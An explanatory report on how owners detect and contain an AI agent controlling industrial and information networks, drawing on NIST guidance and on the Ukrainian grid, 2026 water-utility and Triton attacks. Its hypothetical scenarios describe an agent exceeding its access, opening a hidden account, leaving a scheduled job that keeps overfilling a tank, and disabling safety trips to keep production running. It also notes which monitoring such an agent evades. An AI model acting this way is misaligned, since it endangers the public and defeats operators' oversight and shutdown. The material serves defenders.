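# Detecting and Containing an AI System in Control of Industrial and Information Networks

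## How industrial and information networks are controlled, and where an AI system can be stopped

An AI system controls a network when the commands it issues take effect there, whether they open an account on an office server or start a pump at a water station. It may have that control because the owner connected it, because it went beyond the access the owner gave it, or because it broke in. In each case the owner has to notice the problem, cut the system off without causing more damage than the system was causing, and restore service. Most of the concern is about AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools.

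Information technology (IT) means the computers and networks that store, process and exchange data. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. OT used to have little in common with IT because it was isolated and ran its own protocols on specialised hardware. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (SP 800-82 Revision 3, 2023), that isolation shrank as owners moved to standard computers, operating systems and network protocols. They wanted to see production data in the office and let engineers log in remotely. The connections that allow this also give an intruder, or an AI agent, a way from the office network to the machinery.

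### From the operator's screen to the pump

A hypothetical small water plant, built from the parts that NIST describes, pumps treated water into a hilltop tank that supplies the town. The operator expects a hot weekend and raises the tank's target level from 3 metres to 4.

An operator in a control room sets the water level for a tank to 4 metres. Her screen is part of SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the software operators use to monitor and control a plant or grid. The SCADA server sends the new level, which engineers call a set point, by radio or cable to a programmable logic controller (PLC) at the pump station. A PLC is an industrial computer that reads sensors and controls valves, motors or breakers. This one compares the set point with the reading from a level sensor in the tank, calculates that the water is a metre short, and switches on the pump motor. When the reading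 reaches 4 metres, the PLC switches the motor off. The server polls the PLC at fixed intervals (5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example of such a system), so the operator can watch the level rise on her screen.

Engineers call this a closed loop, because the result feeds back into the next command. Once the loop has its set point, it runs without the operator. If the radio link fails, the controller keeps filling the tank to 4 metres. If an intruder changed the set point to 9 metres, the controller would work towards that level in the same way.

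The operator sees the tank's level only through the same chain she uses to control it. Altered software anywhere along that chain can put a false level on her screen. NIST lists false information among the incidents a plant may face, used either to disguise unauthorised changes or to get operators to do the wrong thing. Someone who climbs the hill and looks into the tank gets a reading that software cannot alter. The water plant here has no safety system, which is a separate automatic system that brings equipment to a safe state when a dangerous limit is reached. Owners often add one where a fault could kill people, as in refineries and chemical works.

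Engineers usually draw these parts as a stack of levels called the Purdue model. The levels below follow the version in the joint guidance on AI in industrial plants from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies.

| Level | General description | In the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Pump motor, level sensor |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC at the pump station |
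| 2 | Local supervision | SCADA server, operator's screen |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | The historian, a database of past readings |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Email, billing, budgets |

The operator's command goes from Level 2 down to Level 0, and the reading comes back up the same way. For security, the levels show where to put barriers. Segmentation divides a network into zones with controlled connections between them. NIST recommends firewall rules that let each level exchange traffic only with adjacent levels, so that an office computer at Level 4 cannot address a controller directly. Many owners put a buffer network, or demilitarised zone, between the office and the plant, where traffic has to stop. Some install a one-way gateway, which can let readings out of the plant and nothing in. NIST also recommends that rules for outbound traffic be as strict as those for inbound traffic,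 but finds that practice varies considerably.

How much an AI system can do therefore depends heavily on its level. CISA and ASD's ACSC say large language models typically sit at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant, and predictive models at Levels 0 to 3. A language model that reads yesterday's tank levels in the office cannot control the pump unless someone has left a connection to the lower levels. Defenders can also disconnect the levels from each other, but the consequences are more serious lower down. Disconnecting Level 3 from Level 4 stops the office from seeing production data. Disconnecting Level 1 from Level 2 leaves the operator unable to monitor the pump or send it commands, while it keeps running at its last set point.

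### Three routes to control

Suppose an AI system sent the command to raise the tank level. If the owner granted it authority, the system has an account on the SCADA server and permission to change set points. If it exceeded its authority, the owner gave it narrower access, perhaps permission to read the historian, and it used a password it found to reach the server. If it intruded, the owner gave it no access, and it entered through a software flaw or with a stolen credential (a password, key or token that proves an identity to a computer system).

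The route affects whether anyone treats the matter as an incident. NIST's current guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), takes its definition of a cybersecurity incident from US federal law. An incident is an occurrence that jeopardises information or an information system "without lawful authority", or that violates or threatens to violate law, security policy or rules of acceptable use. Intrusion plainly fits, and so does an agent that exceeds its authority. An agent that overfills the tank while using exactly the permissions it has may fit neither part of this definition. NIST's guide for plants is broader, and suggests that a response plan include a class for accidental actions by authorised personnel. An owner who connects an AI agent would do well to include the agent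 in that class, or staff may not use the plan when the tank overflows.

An agent that exceeds its authority also leaves different evidence than an intruder does. The warning signs NIST lists are largely traces of a break-in, such as repeated failed logins, locked accounts, remote logins by people who are on holiday, cleared event logs and disabled antivirus software. The agent starts from a valid account, so the log may hold no failed logins. Its traces are in what the account did next, for example creating a new account that nobody ordered, changing a configuration without a work order, or connecting two machines that had never exchanged data. A new connection is easier to notice in a plant than in an office because OT traffic is more regular and predictable.

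Monitoring logins and connections doesn't help when the agent acts within its authority, because every login is valid and every connection has been used before. The problem is the command itself, which shows up in the industrial process as a set point outside the usual range, a pump running at an odd hour, or a tank that is too full. Operators are best placed to notice these signs, but they need to know how the process normally runs.

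In practice, the three kinds of evidence are hard to tell apart, because an intruder with a stolen password looks like its owner. The problem is worse in OT, where several people often share one login. If the log shows that the shared account "operator" raised the set point at three in the morning, the command could have come from the night shift, an AI agent or someone who had broken into the building. NIST suggests comparing such entries with physical access records, which establish whether anyone was in the room. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to log an AI system under its own identity, distinct from any ordinary user or machine. This costs little and identifies the actions of an AI system the owner installed, but not those of one using somebody else's password.

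### Stopping the access and stopping the model

Shutting down an AI agent can mean either access containment or source shutdown. Access containment cuts off the accounts, connections and any compromised machines that the agent uses to act on the network. Source shutdown stops the AI model where it runs, which may be on a computer in the plant or in another company's data centre. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell owners to ask vendors where their models are hosted and whether the product can work without a permanent connection to the vendor's cloud.

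To see why the difference matters, suppose the water plant's utility uses an AI agent to plan its pumping. The model runs in the provider's data centre. A small program on a Level 3 server in the plant sends readings to the model and brings set points back, using an account in the agent's name. The agent has gone beyond its task. It has opened a second account and scheduled a job on the server that raises the tank's set point every hour, and the tank is nearly full.

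The utility acts first. Its staff delete the scheduled job, disable both accounts, block the connection to the provider and put the set point back to 4 metres, and the pump stops. The model is still running, though. If it also holds a credential for the maintenance contractor's remote link, or for another utility down the valley, it can keep working through those, and nobody at the plant can see whether it does.

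If the provider instead acts first and stops the model, the model makes no further decisions at this plant or any other. But the scheduled job runs without the model. It raises the set point again on the hour, the controller follows the new setting, and water overflows. Anyone with the password can also still use the second account.

The network's owner and the model's operator each have a shutoff switch, and neither switch can replace the other. They also have different information. Nelson and colleagues point out that a service provider may detect malicious activity sooner than its customers because it can compare events across all of them. They advise organisations to specify in the contract what a provider may do on their behalf, including whether it may deactivate a service immediately to contain an incident. They also advise organisations to consider authorising internet and cloud providers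 to act automatically, for example against a large flood of hostile traffic. The same arrangement would work for an AI provider with little change. Within the organisation, they recommend that the policy name the roles with authority to disconnect or shut down equipment.

After an intrusion, shutting down the model at its source is harder, because there is no contract and the network's owner may not know whose computers the model is running on. NIST's list of outside parties to contact during recovery includes internet service providers and the "owners of the attacking systems". With an AI agent, contacting them could be the only way to get the model shut down at its source, and someone has to work out whom to contact.

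### Detection, containment, eradication and recovery

Incident response has its own vocabulary, which people often use loosely. Nelson and colleagues give the terms fairly exact meanings.

Detection means finding and analysing possible attacks and compromises. The analysis is needed because most odd events are harmless, and someone has to decide which are not. At the water plant, an odd event might be a high-level alarm or a log entry for an account that nobody recognises. If an event meets criteria that the organisation wrote beforehand, the organisation declares an incident, which starts the response.

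Containment means keeping an incident from expanding, for example by disabling the agent's accounts or blocking its link to the provider. A containment measure can be crude if it is quick. The guidance suggests deciding in advance how long each kind of measure may stay in place, from an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours to a permanent fix.

The next step is eradication, which the guidance defines as mitigating the incident's effects. In practice, the team removes whatever would let the intruder stay or return by deleting malicious software, disabling breached accounts, and fixing the flaws that let it in. Nelson and colleagues warn that a team examining only the machines it suspects may underestimate the incident and let it continue elsewhere indefinitely. In the water plant, the team would have to find the scheduled job before deleting it, and the job is on a server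 that has been working normally.

Recovery means restoring systems and operations and confirming that they work normally. Staff check backups for signs of compromise before using them, restore essential services in the right order, and check the restored systems before putting them back into use. The guidance includes the option of replacing the hardware of every compromised system when the team never fully uncovers a highly sophisticated intruder's methods.

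These activities overlap, and recovery may begin during the response. The previous edition, published in 2012 when response and recovery usually took a day or two, drew the activities as a cycle. The current edition describes response and recovery as taking weeks or months. It also acknowledges that watching an intruder yields evidence about where else it has been but gives it more time to reach other systems, a conflict that reordering the activities doesn't remove.

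### Why the order of priorities changes in a plant

In an office network, the first concerns are usually the confidentiality and integrity of data. Because a short outage is only a nuisance, staff can disconnect or restart a suspect server without asking permission first.

NIST ranks priorities differently for operational technology (OT), putting safety first, then integrity and availability, then confidentiality, because software in a plant acts directly on the physical world. Many industrial processes run continuously, and owners often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead, so even restarting a component may be unacceptable. NIST therefore tells defenders that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

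Containment can cause harm if it leaves a process in the wrong state. Stopping a pump is right when the agent is overfilling a town's water tank, but it would cut off the town's water if the agent had let the tank run nearly dry while the fire brigade was drawing on it. The safe state of a process is the condition in which it does least harm, and for this pump that may be "on" or "off" depending on the water level. Whoever orders the disconnection has to know the level first, preferably from a source other than a screen the agent may have altered.

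In their general advice, Nelson and colleagues suggest configuring security software to carry out some containment automatically, for instance by moving a compromised machine to an isolated network. This suits laptops, but in a plant the isolated machine might be the SCADA server, and the alarm might be false. NIST asks owners to consider how automatic blocking could affect OT before they install it, and suggests placing it higher up, for example at the boundary with the office network, where a mistake is less likely to interrupt control of the process.

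The alternative to a sudden stop is to reduce automation in stages. NIST describes a plant that can move from normal operation with full automation, through an emergency mode with less automation and more work for the operators, to manual operation with none. At the water plant, that would mean sending someone to the pump station to run the motor by hand, and cutting the controller's connections only once that person is in place. This takes time because pump stations are often remote and unstaffed. NIST therefore suggests setting alarms to sound earlier where responders have far to travel, and building in remote shutdowns or disconnections that limit the harm until they arrive.

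A plant may also have to stop when nothing is wrong with its controllers. NIST notes that if production depends on business software for orders or billing, an incident confined to the IT network can lead to the OT being disconnected or shut down.

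## The attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016: restoring service by hand

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. (A circuit breaker in a substation is a large switch that connects or disconnects a power line.) The companies could not close the breakers from their control computers, so they switched to manual operation and restored power in most places in under six hours. A year later, an attack on a single substation blacked out part of Kyiv. This time a program apparently issued the commands, and workers again restored power by hand.

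People planned both attacks without AI, but the power companies were in much the same position as the owner of a network that an AI agent has taken over. The attackers were sending valid commands to the companies' equipment, and the companies had to restore service long before they could trust their computers again.

*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC and SANS, describes the 2015 attack in detail. E-ISAC is the North American power industry's centre for sharing information about threats, and SANS is a security training institute. A US government team also interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations, and CISA published the findings in *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. The team could not examine the technical evidence itself, but the interviews and documents supported one another.

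### Six months inside the network

The intruders started in the office networks. In the spring of 2015 they emailed staff infected Word and Excel files, which installed BlackEnergy 3, malware that gave them a remote connection. They collected passwords and moved from machine to machine until they could log in as authorised users. The passwords also worked on the virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection from the office network into the control network. The VPN apparently required no second proof of identity. E-ISAC and SANS estimate that the intruders had access for more than six months before the outage.

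The intruders needed some of that time to learn how the grid worked. Each of the three companies used a different system to manage its local network, and the intruders learned to operate all of them. They also wrote malicious firmware (the software built into a device) for the converters that pass commands from the control network to substation equipment. E-ISAC and SANS think the intruders first tested it on their own equipment. At one or more of the companies, the intruders found the backup power supply on the network and set it to switch off during the attack.

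Most of these steps would have left traces, but according to press reports nobody was continuously monitoring the control networks. Monitoring advice from the two organisations, or from CISA, would have helped a defender find the traces below.

| Stage | What the intruders did | What a defender could have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Installed malware on office computers | Connections to unfamiliar outside addresses |
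| Spread | Stole passwords and manipulated the system that manages accounts | Accounts doing things their owners never did |
| Control network | Logged in through the staff VPN | Connections at odd hours, or unusually long or frequent ones |
| Final preparation | Installed disk-wiping software and rescheduled the backup power | New programs on operators' computers, and a settings change that nobody had ordered |

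A single odd login could be an engineer working late, but several of these traces in the same network would have been much harder to explain as normal work. E-ISAC and SANS also advise defenders to ask operators whether anything strange has happened, because an intruder may try out a few commands before the real attack.

The attackers' long preparation gave the defenders months to notice the intrusion. An AI agent that could learn three unfamiliar control systems in days would leave them much less time. Researchers have begun to test how fast agents can work on industrial equipment.

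### Loss of control and loss of view

The attack began at about 3:30 p.m. and reached all three companies within 30 minutes. According to CISA, several people operated the breakers remotely. They used the same control software as the operators, who could only watch. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes operators seeing the cursors move across their screens and finding that the intruders had changed their passwords. E-ISAC and SANS count at least 27 substations taken offline but think the true number is higher. Kyivoblenergo, one of the three companies, reported that 30 of its own substations went offline.

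Engineers call it loss of control when operators can no longer make the equipment do what they want, and loss of view when they can no longer see what state it is in. In the first minutes, the Ukrainian operators had lost control but could still see the breakers opening. The intruders then wiped workstations and servers. At 6 p.m. they cut the backup power to one control centre so that its system could not restart, which left the staff there with neither control nor view.

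Loss of control caused the blackout, and loss of view prolonged it. The malware alone did neither. E-ISAC and SANS stress that BlackEnergy 3 and the disk-wiping program, KillDisk, had no components that could have opened a breaker. Even if an antivirus scan had removed both programs, the intruders could still have opened the breakers with their stolen passwords and the operators' own software.

The malicious firmware had permanently disabled converters at the substations, so commands could not get through even from a recovered workstation. A crew at the substation can still check the breaker and close it by hand, but the control room then depends on the crew to report what has happened. The intruders had interfered with telephones too, flooding at least one company's call centre with thousands of calls. E-ISAC and SANS first thought this was an attempt to hide the extent of the outage, but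 later concluded that it was more likely meant to frustrate customers.

Crews also have to disable remote commands before closing a breaker by hand, or an intruder could simply open it again. E-ISAC and SANS therefore advise companies to rehearse cutting off remote access and separating the control network from other networks. They also suggest limiting each workstation to one part of the grid, so that an intruder who takes over one workstation cannot open every breaker. CISA tells owners to assume in their plans that the control system "is actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". This would also be a sensible assumption for an AI agent, whether it is hostile or only mistaken.

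The three companies restored power within hours, but two months after the attack they were all still running with restrictions. Sobczak and Behr report that the companies could not trust their networks enough to give up manual operation. The US government attributed the attack to Russian state actors in 2021.

### A program in place of the people

The attack of 17 December 2016 hit a single large substation at Ukrenergo, the company that runs Ukraine's high-voltage transmission grid. MIT Technology Review's *A Hack Used to Plunge Ukraine Into Darkness Could Still Do Way* reports that 20 percent of Kyiv lost power. Workers closed the breakers about an hour later, according to Neowin's *New study hints at the potential motives behind the 2016 blackout*.

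In June 2017 two security companies, ESET and Dragos, published analyses of the malware they linked to the attack. ESET named it Industroyer and Dragos named it CrashOverride. E-ISAC and SANS's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) summarises how it worked. A launcher held two preset dates, 17 and 20 December 2016. When the date came, it started modules that could send breaker commands in the protocols that substations use. One or two hours later, it started another module that destroyed data to slow the recovery. Some modules could also map the equipment around them without instructions from outside.

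Joe Slowik of Dragos, in *Anatomy of an attack* (2019), calls the 2016 malware the first to produce its effect on a grid "semi-autonomously", after an intrusion that used common methods. People had broken in, chosen the substation, entered the settings for it, and decided the date and the order of the steps. The malware carried out only the last stage, which people had done by hand in 2015.

ESET thought Industroyer had probably caused the blackout, and Dragos said it had confirmed this. E-ISAC and SANS were more cautious and rated the link 3 out of 5, or "possibly true", because Ukrenergo had not said that it found the malware on its network. (One of their three authors worked at Dragos and took no part in the scoring.) Dragos later went back to the malware's code and Ukrenergo's network logs, which makes its case stronger than it was in 2017.

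That later work also changed Dragos's view of what the attackers wanted. An hour's blackout seemed a small result for such elaborate malware, and Dragos argues that it was only a first step. The malware also tried to disable protective relays, which detect a dangerous current and open a breaker before the current damages lines or transformers. Dragos thinks the attackers wanted to disable the relays so that equipment could be physically destroyed. Because the attempt failed, this intention can only be inferred from the code and the order of events.

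If Dragos is right, the danger could have come from the hurried restoration, because closing breakers while the relays are not working sends current through unprotected equipment. Manual operation gets around a compromised control system, but crews still rely on protective devices that an intruder may have reached. They need to check those devices before they restore power, even though this prolongs the blackout.

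Industroyer is an imperfect precedent for an AI agent because it followed a plan written in advance. When its attack on the relays failed, it did not diagnose the failure and try another method, as an agent that could read the results of its commands might have done. The 2015 attackers are a closer precedent in this respect because they adapted to three different systems. A capable agent could combine their flexibility with a program's speed, and could attack many substations without needing an operator for each.

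The two attacks also call for different containment. Cutting the remote connections in 2015 would have stopped the attackers from operating the systems, but not the cut to backup power they had already scheduled. In 2016 it would have been too late, because the malware was inside the network and set to run on a fixed date without further instructions from outside. An AI agent could leave a similar program behind, as with the scheduled job at the hypothetical water plant, so defenders still have to search for such programs after they cut the agent's connection.

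### What manual operation requires

Manual operation worked in Ukraine because the companies' staff could reach the substations and operate the equipment there by hand. Not every owner could do the same. A company with 30 substations offline needs enough trained staff to visit them, with keys, vehicles and daylight or lamps. The equipment needs local controls that work without the network. An owner who replaces a hand-operated valve with one that moves only on a computer's command loses the ability to operate it by hand, possibly without anyone having decided to give that up.

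Crews and the control room also have to talk to each other, because breakers closed in the wrong order can overload a line. E-ISAC and SANS advise companies to set up alternative communications for essential services. If the telephones run through the compromised network or depend on its backup power, they may fail too.

Spare equipment matters more for ending manual operation than for starting it. Until a company replaces its ruined converters, someone has to stay at the substation or keep going back. E-ISAC and SANS recommend working out in advance how many spares would be needed, arranging to borrow from other utilities, and keeping protected copies of controller programs, settings and firmware. Companies also have to practise, with IT staff and plant operators in the same exercise, because the IT staff know how to cut the connections and the operators know how that affects the process.

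Even a well-prepared company may not be able to keep operating by hand. A breaker stays closed once somebody closes it, but a treatment plant or furnace may need constant adjustment. After an attack in 2019, the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro needed much more manual work to keep plants running.

SANS's *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (2025), a survey of 330 people who work in industrial security, gives some evidence of how long a company might have to operate by hand. SANS reports that 21.5 percent of organisations had an incident during the year, that 40 percent of those incidents disrupted operations, and that nearly 20 percent took more than a month to fix. The last two percentages come from a small sample (21.5 percent of 330 is about 71), and an organisation can restore normal service long before it finishes repairs. Still, a plan for manual operation that covers one weekend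 would be too short for some of these cases.

### The attacks of summer 2026

The attacks on American water utilities in July 2026 tested manual operation at many small organisations at once. On 26 and 27 July, attackers targeted more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota. By the end of the month, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents. CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed systems that attackers targeted in July, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026).

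The method was much simpler than in Ukraine. The attackers reached the utilities' PLCs directly over the internet and changed their passwords and network addresses, so operators could no longer monitor or control the equipment. The attackers didn't need to spend months in an office network first, so they left no early traces like those the Ukrainian companies could have found. The useful precaution was to take the controllers off the public internet beforehand, as the US agencies advise.

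Most water utilities coped when they were attacked. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* (2026) describes staff shutting down the control computers and going out to run the equipment by hand. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that Plymouth, South St. Paul and Maple Plain kept their services going this way. In Braham, the well and treatment plant shut down until operators restored them. Officials in all four places said the water stayed safe.

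Elsewhere, the FBI reported flooding and loss of pressure. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, and some utilities told customers to boil their water. CISA also refers to "sustained manual operations", which are hard for a utility with a handful of employees. Many small utilities installed remote control because they didn't have the staff to visit every pump and tank, so they are the most likely to need manual operation and the least able to keep it going.

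Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a separate CISA advisory on related attacks, in which intruders altered the data on operators' screens and disabled alarms and shutdown functions. This is worse than a lockout, because a locked-out operator knows at once that something is wrong and can send someone to the pump, while an operator with a normal-looking screen and no alarm has no reason to.

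Nobody has firmly established who attacked the water systems. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency named no country or group in their joint warning. According to *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* (Turan, 2026), US officials thought Iranian hackers were the likely culprits, but investigators were also considering whether the attackers had disguised their identity. In August two groups with Iranian links, APT IRAN and CyberAv3ngers, claimed the Minnesota attack. Their claims are weak evidence because such groups gain from taking credit. An advisory that CISA published days before the attack is stronger evidence, as it described Iranian-affiliated hackers exploiting PLCs in water systems. In late August CISA was still not naming a culprit.

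A small British gas-fired power plant also went offline for four days in July. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) attributes both the length of the outage and the suspicion of Iran to the *Telegraph*'s sources. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed only that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator". The authorities have not published how the attackers got in or why recovery took so long. Infostart's *Iráni hackerek napokra leállítottak egy brit erőművet* (2026) describes the site as a peaking plant, which starts automatically when the grid suddenly needs more power. A plant like this may have no operators on site, which could explain part of the delay, but that is a guess.

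The outage had no noticeable effect on Britain's electricity supply. A government source quoted in Business Today's *Landmark hit* (2026) said the plant was "nowhere near" the size at which an owner must legally report a cyber incident. Peaking plants typically produce about 15 megawatts each, but Britain has around 300 of them, with a combined capacity of 4 to 7 gigawatts. An attack on many at once could affect the whole grid, while each owner might still be too small to have to report it.

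## The 2017 attack on a Saudi plant's safety system

The attackers who blacked out part of Kyiv in 2016 apparently also tried to disable the relays that protect grid equipment. In 2017, intruders at a refinery in Saudi Arabia got further with a similar idea, putting malware into the controllers that shut the plant down when conditions become dangerous. Bugs in the malware, known as Triton or Trisis, set off two emergency shutdowns, in June and August. Nobody recognised the June shutdown as an attack, which gave the intruders two more months.

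People carried out this attack too, without AI. But an owner who lets an AI system run equipment usually relies on a separate safety system to catch the AI's mistakes, and the intruders in Saudi Arabia reached such a system over the network.

### How a safety system decides to stop a plant

A safety system needs sensors that measure the process, a controller that checks whether the readings are dangerous, and equipment such as valves that can stop the process. A hypothetical vessel normally runs at a pressure of 12 bar and could burst above 20. The ordinary control system keeps the pressure near 12 by continually adjusting valves. The safety system has its own pressure sensors and does nothing until they read 18, when it automatically closes the feed valve. Engineers call this a trip. E&E News compares such equipment to a household circuit breaker, which also acts automatically.

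CISA's *HatMan* (2019), an analysis of the malware, describes safety controllers as similar to ordinary PLCs but with more emphasis on reliability and predictable failure. Engineers can make failure predictable by using an electric current to hold the feed valve open against a spring. If the controller fails or someone cuts the cable, the current stops and the spring closes the valve.

The Saudi plant used Tricon controllers, made by Schneider Electric. According to Control Global's *U.S. NRC Certifies Invensys' Triconex Controller Version 10*, a Tricon combines three isolated control systems that run in parallel and decide by a two-out-of-three vote. If one calculates 19 bar while the others calculate 12, the plant keeps running and engineers can look into the fault. If one stops working, the other two can still shut the plant down. Schneider Electric's *Why triple modular redundancy matters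 in safety systems* (2022) presents this as a balance between stopping safely and continuing to run despite a fault. Voting protects against a fault in one processor, but not against someone loading the same altered program into all three, because they will all produce the same wrong result.

A safety controller can also trip the plant when it detects a fault in itself. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a turbine that stopped for this reason and classifies the shutdown as intended protection. A plant can therefore trip while its pressures and temperatures are all normal, which is apparently what happened in Saudi Arabia.

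### Two shutdowns in one summer

US prosecutors refer only to a foreign refinery, but E&E News identifies it as Petro Rabigh, a refining and chemical complex on the Red Sea. Much of the public account comes from Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the August shutdown, and from a US indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* notes that an indictment is only an allegation.

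The intruders entered the office network in May 2017, according to the indictment summarised in Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, though Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, put their arrival in 2014. The intruders used stolen credentials and the historian, the plant's database of past readings, to reach an engineering workstation connected to the safety controllers. A buffer network should have stopped them, but Gutmanis found its firewall badly configured.

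In June they installed an early version of Triton on one controller. The controller's own checks detected the code and shut the refinery down within minutes. It was a Saturday evening during Ramadan, and only a skeleton crew was at work. Schneider Electric examined the controller and found no fault, and the plant restarted.

The intruders came back with an improved version of the malware, which spread to other controllers within hours. On 4 August, at 7:43 p.m., the safety system took part of the complex offline. Engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. By then the malware had reached six controllers, including some that supervised burners and sulphur recovery, where a failure could have released toxic hydrogen sulphide gas.

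The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the August trip to bugs in the malware, which the controllers' self-checks detected as an anomaly. CISA's analysts fixed the known bugs in a copy and confirmed that it could then run any code an attacker wanted on a Tricon, so the self-checks might not have exposed the next version.

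### The investigation in August

After the August trip, the plant's engineers looked beyond the controllers and found unexplained traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations, although the two were supposed to be isolated. The antivirus software had also flagged a tool for stealing passwords. Gutmanis's team then found Triton's files on an engineering workstation. For a time, nobody could rule out that an employee was responsible.

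The intruders noticed the investigation and began deleting their tools. Staff changed passwords and added a login code sent by text message, but E&E News reports that the intruders had already changed phone numbers in the company's contact lists so that they would receive the codes. A team that plans to cut off an AI agent should keep a copy of its contact list where the agent cannot change it. The responders also worried that the intruders had left programs set to cause damage as soon as the intruders lost their connection.

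Saudi Aramco's specialists investigated first but could not count all the infections or remove the intruders, so the plant hired the security company FireEye to do it. According to the FBI, the intruders got back into a file server after that summer to learn how the plant had responded. An AI agent with access to such a server could read the response plan in seconds, so operators should keep the plan elsewhere, preferably on paper.

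### Why the June shutdown did not expose the intruders

Gutmanis and Schneider Electric disagree about the June inquiry. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), Gutmanis says Schneider Electric collected logs, checked the machine's mechanics and wrongly treated the trip as a mechanical failure. Schneider Electric replies that it had nobody on site. It says the plant removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in the United States, and that disconnecting them from power erased their memory. CISA found that Triton's changes disappeared when a controller fully reset, which supports the point about memory.

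If so, the laboratory could not have found Triton by examining the controller, but there was other evidence in the plant. Gutmanis says the intruders ran programs there several times between June and the August trip, and investigators could have found the traffic passing through the badly configured firewall. According to CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019), the June inquiry covered the mechanics and the engineering but not cybersecurity. Engineers are usually responsible for safety systems, and they had no particular reason to suspect an intruder.

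The clean test result should have made them more suspicious. A safety system trips because the process is dangerous, a part has failed, or someone has changed something, perhaps by mistake. In June the process looked normal and the controller passed its tests, so an unauthorised change was a serious possibility, along with an intermittent fault that the tests had missed.

Intermittent faults are much more common than attacks, so a plant cannot treat every trip as an intrusion. It could instead call in security staff whenever a trip has neither a dangerous reading nor a broken part to explain it. Before anyone cuts power to the controller, security staff should copy its memory and compare the running program with a master copy stored offline. They should also check who has recently logged in to the engineering workstation. These steps might delay the restart, but CyberScoop reports that the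 June outage lasted about a week anyway.

The same rule would help detect an AI agent. An agent experimenting with unfamiliar equipment may trip it by accident, as these intruders did, and the trip could be the first visible sign of the agent.

### The key switch

Every Tricon has a physical key switch that can't be turned over a network. Engineers turn it to "program" when they want to load new code. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), a US government advisory, states that the key had to be in this position for Triton to install itself. At Petro Rabigh, someone had left it there on controllers that were running the plant, presumably so that engineers could make changes without walking to the cabinets. According to Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident*, the cabinets were also unlocked.

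The FBI advises owners to audit the keys regularly and to display an alarm on operators' screens whenever a controller is in program mode. An intruder who controls the screens could suppress that alarm, so someone still has to inspect the cabinets in person. CISA found that Triton, once installed, accepted instructions regardless of the key's position, so a compromised controller has to be cleaned before the key can protect it again.

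### What independence is worth

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, wants control systems to be independent of the safety systems that back them up. Some hypothetical numbers show why.

Suppose ordinary control fails in 1 of 10 dangerous situations, and the safety system fails in 1 of 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1/10 × 1/100 of the situations, or 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose an intruder controls both systems in 5% of dangerous situations and makes both fail. In the other 95%, they fail independently as before. The chance that both fail is then

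0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095,

or about 5.1%. That is 51 times the original risk, although neither system has become less reliable in ordinary use.

| Illustrative case | Both systems fail |
|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.1% |
| Intruder controls both in 5% of situations | 5.1% |
| The same, with a safety system ten times as reliable | 5.0% |
| Original safety system, intruder controls both in 1% of situations | 1.1% |

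Almost all of the risk now comes from the shared access, so reducing that access lowers the risk far more than buying a much better safety system does.

The calculation probably understates the danger, because it assumes a fixed number of dangerous situations. HSE points out that a failing control system can require the safety system to act more often. An intruder who controls the process can create dangerous situations on purpose. At Petro Rabigh the intruders had also breached the ordinary control system, which came from a different manufacturer. They could have caused an emergency and disabled the response to it, and E&E News concludes that the outcome depended on their restraint.

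An AI controller could cause the same problem without being hostile. If its task is to maximise production and it can write to both systems, it might turn off a trip that keeps interrupting production. Human operators often bypassed the safety logic in older plants for the same reason, according to SA Instrumentation & Control (2025).

### Keeping the safety system out of an AI controller's reach

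Under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, owners have to consider separating the safety system from the control system. The 61508 Association (2023), a safety-standards industry group, lists the parts to consider: the sensors, the controller, the wiring, and the valves or other devices that act on the process. If an AI controller and the safety system read the same pressure sensor, one false reading affects both. Separate sensors also let staff compare the two readings and treat a growing difference as an early warning.

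The two systems also need separate credentials, stored where the AI system cannot access them. Newer Triconex controllers can require a digital signature on new programs, but CISA warns that the certificates are on the programming workstation. So anyone who controls the workstation can sign a malicious program.

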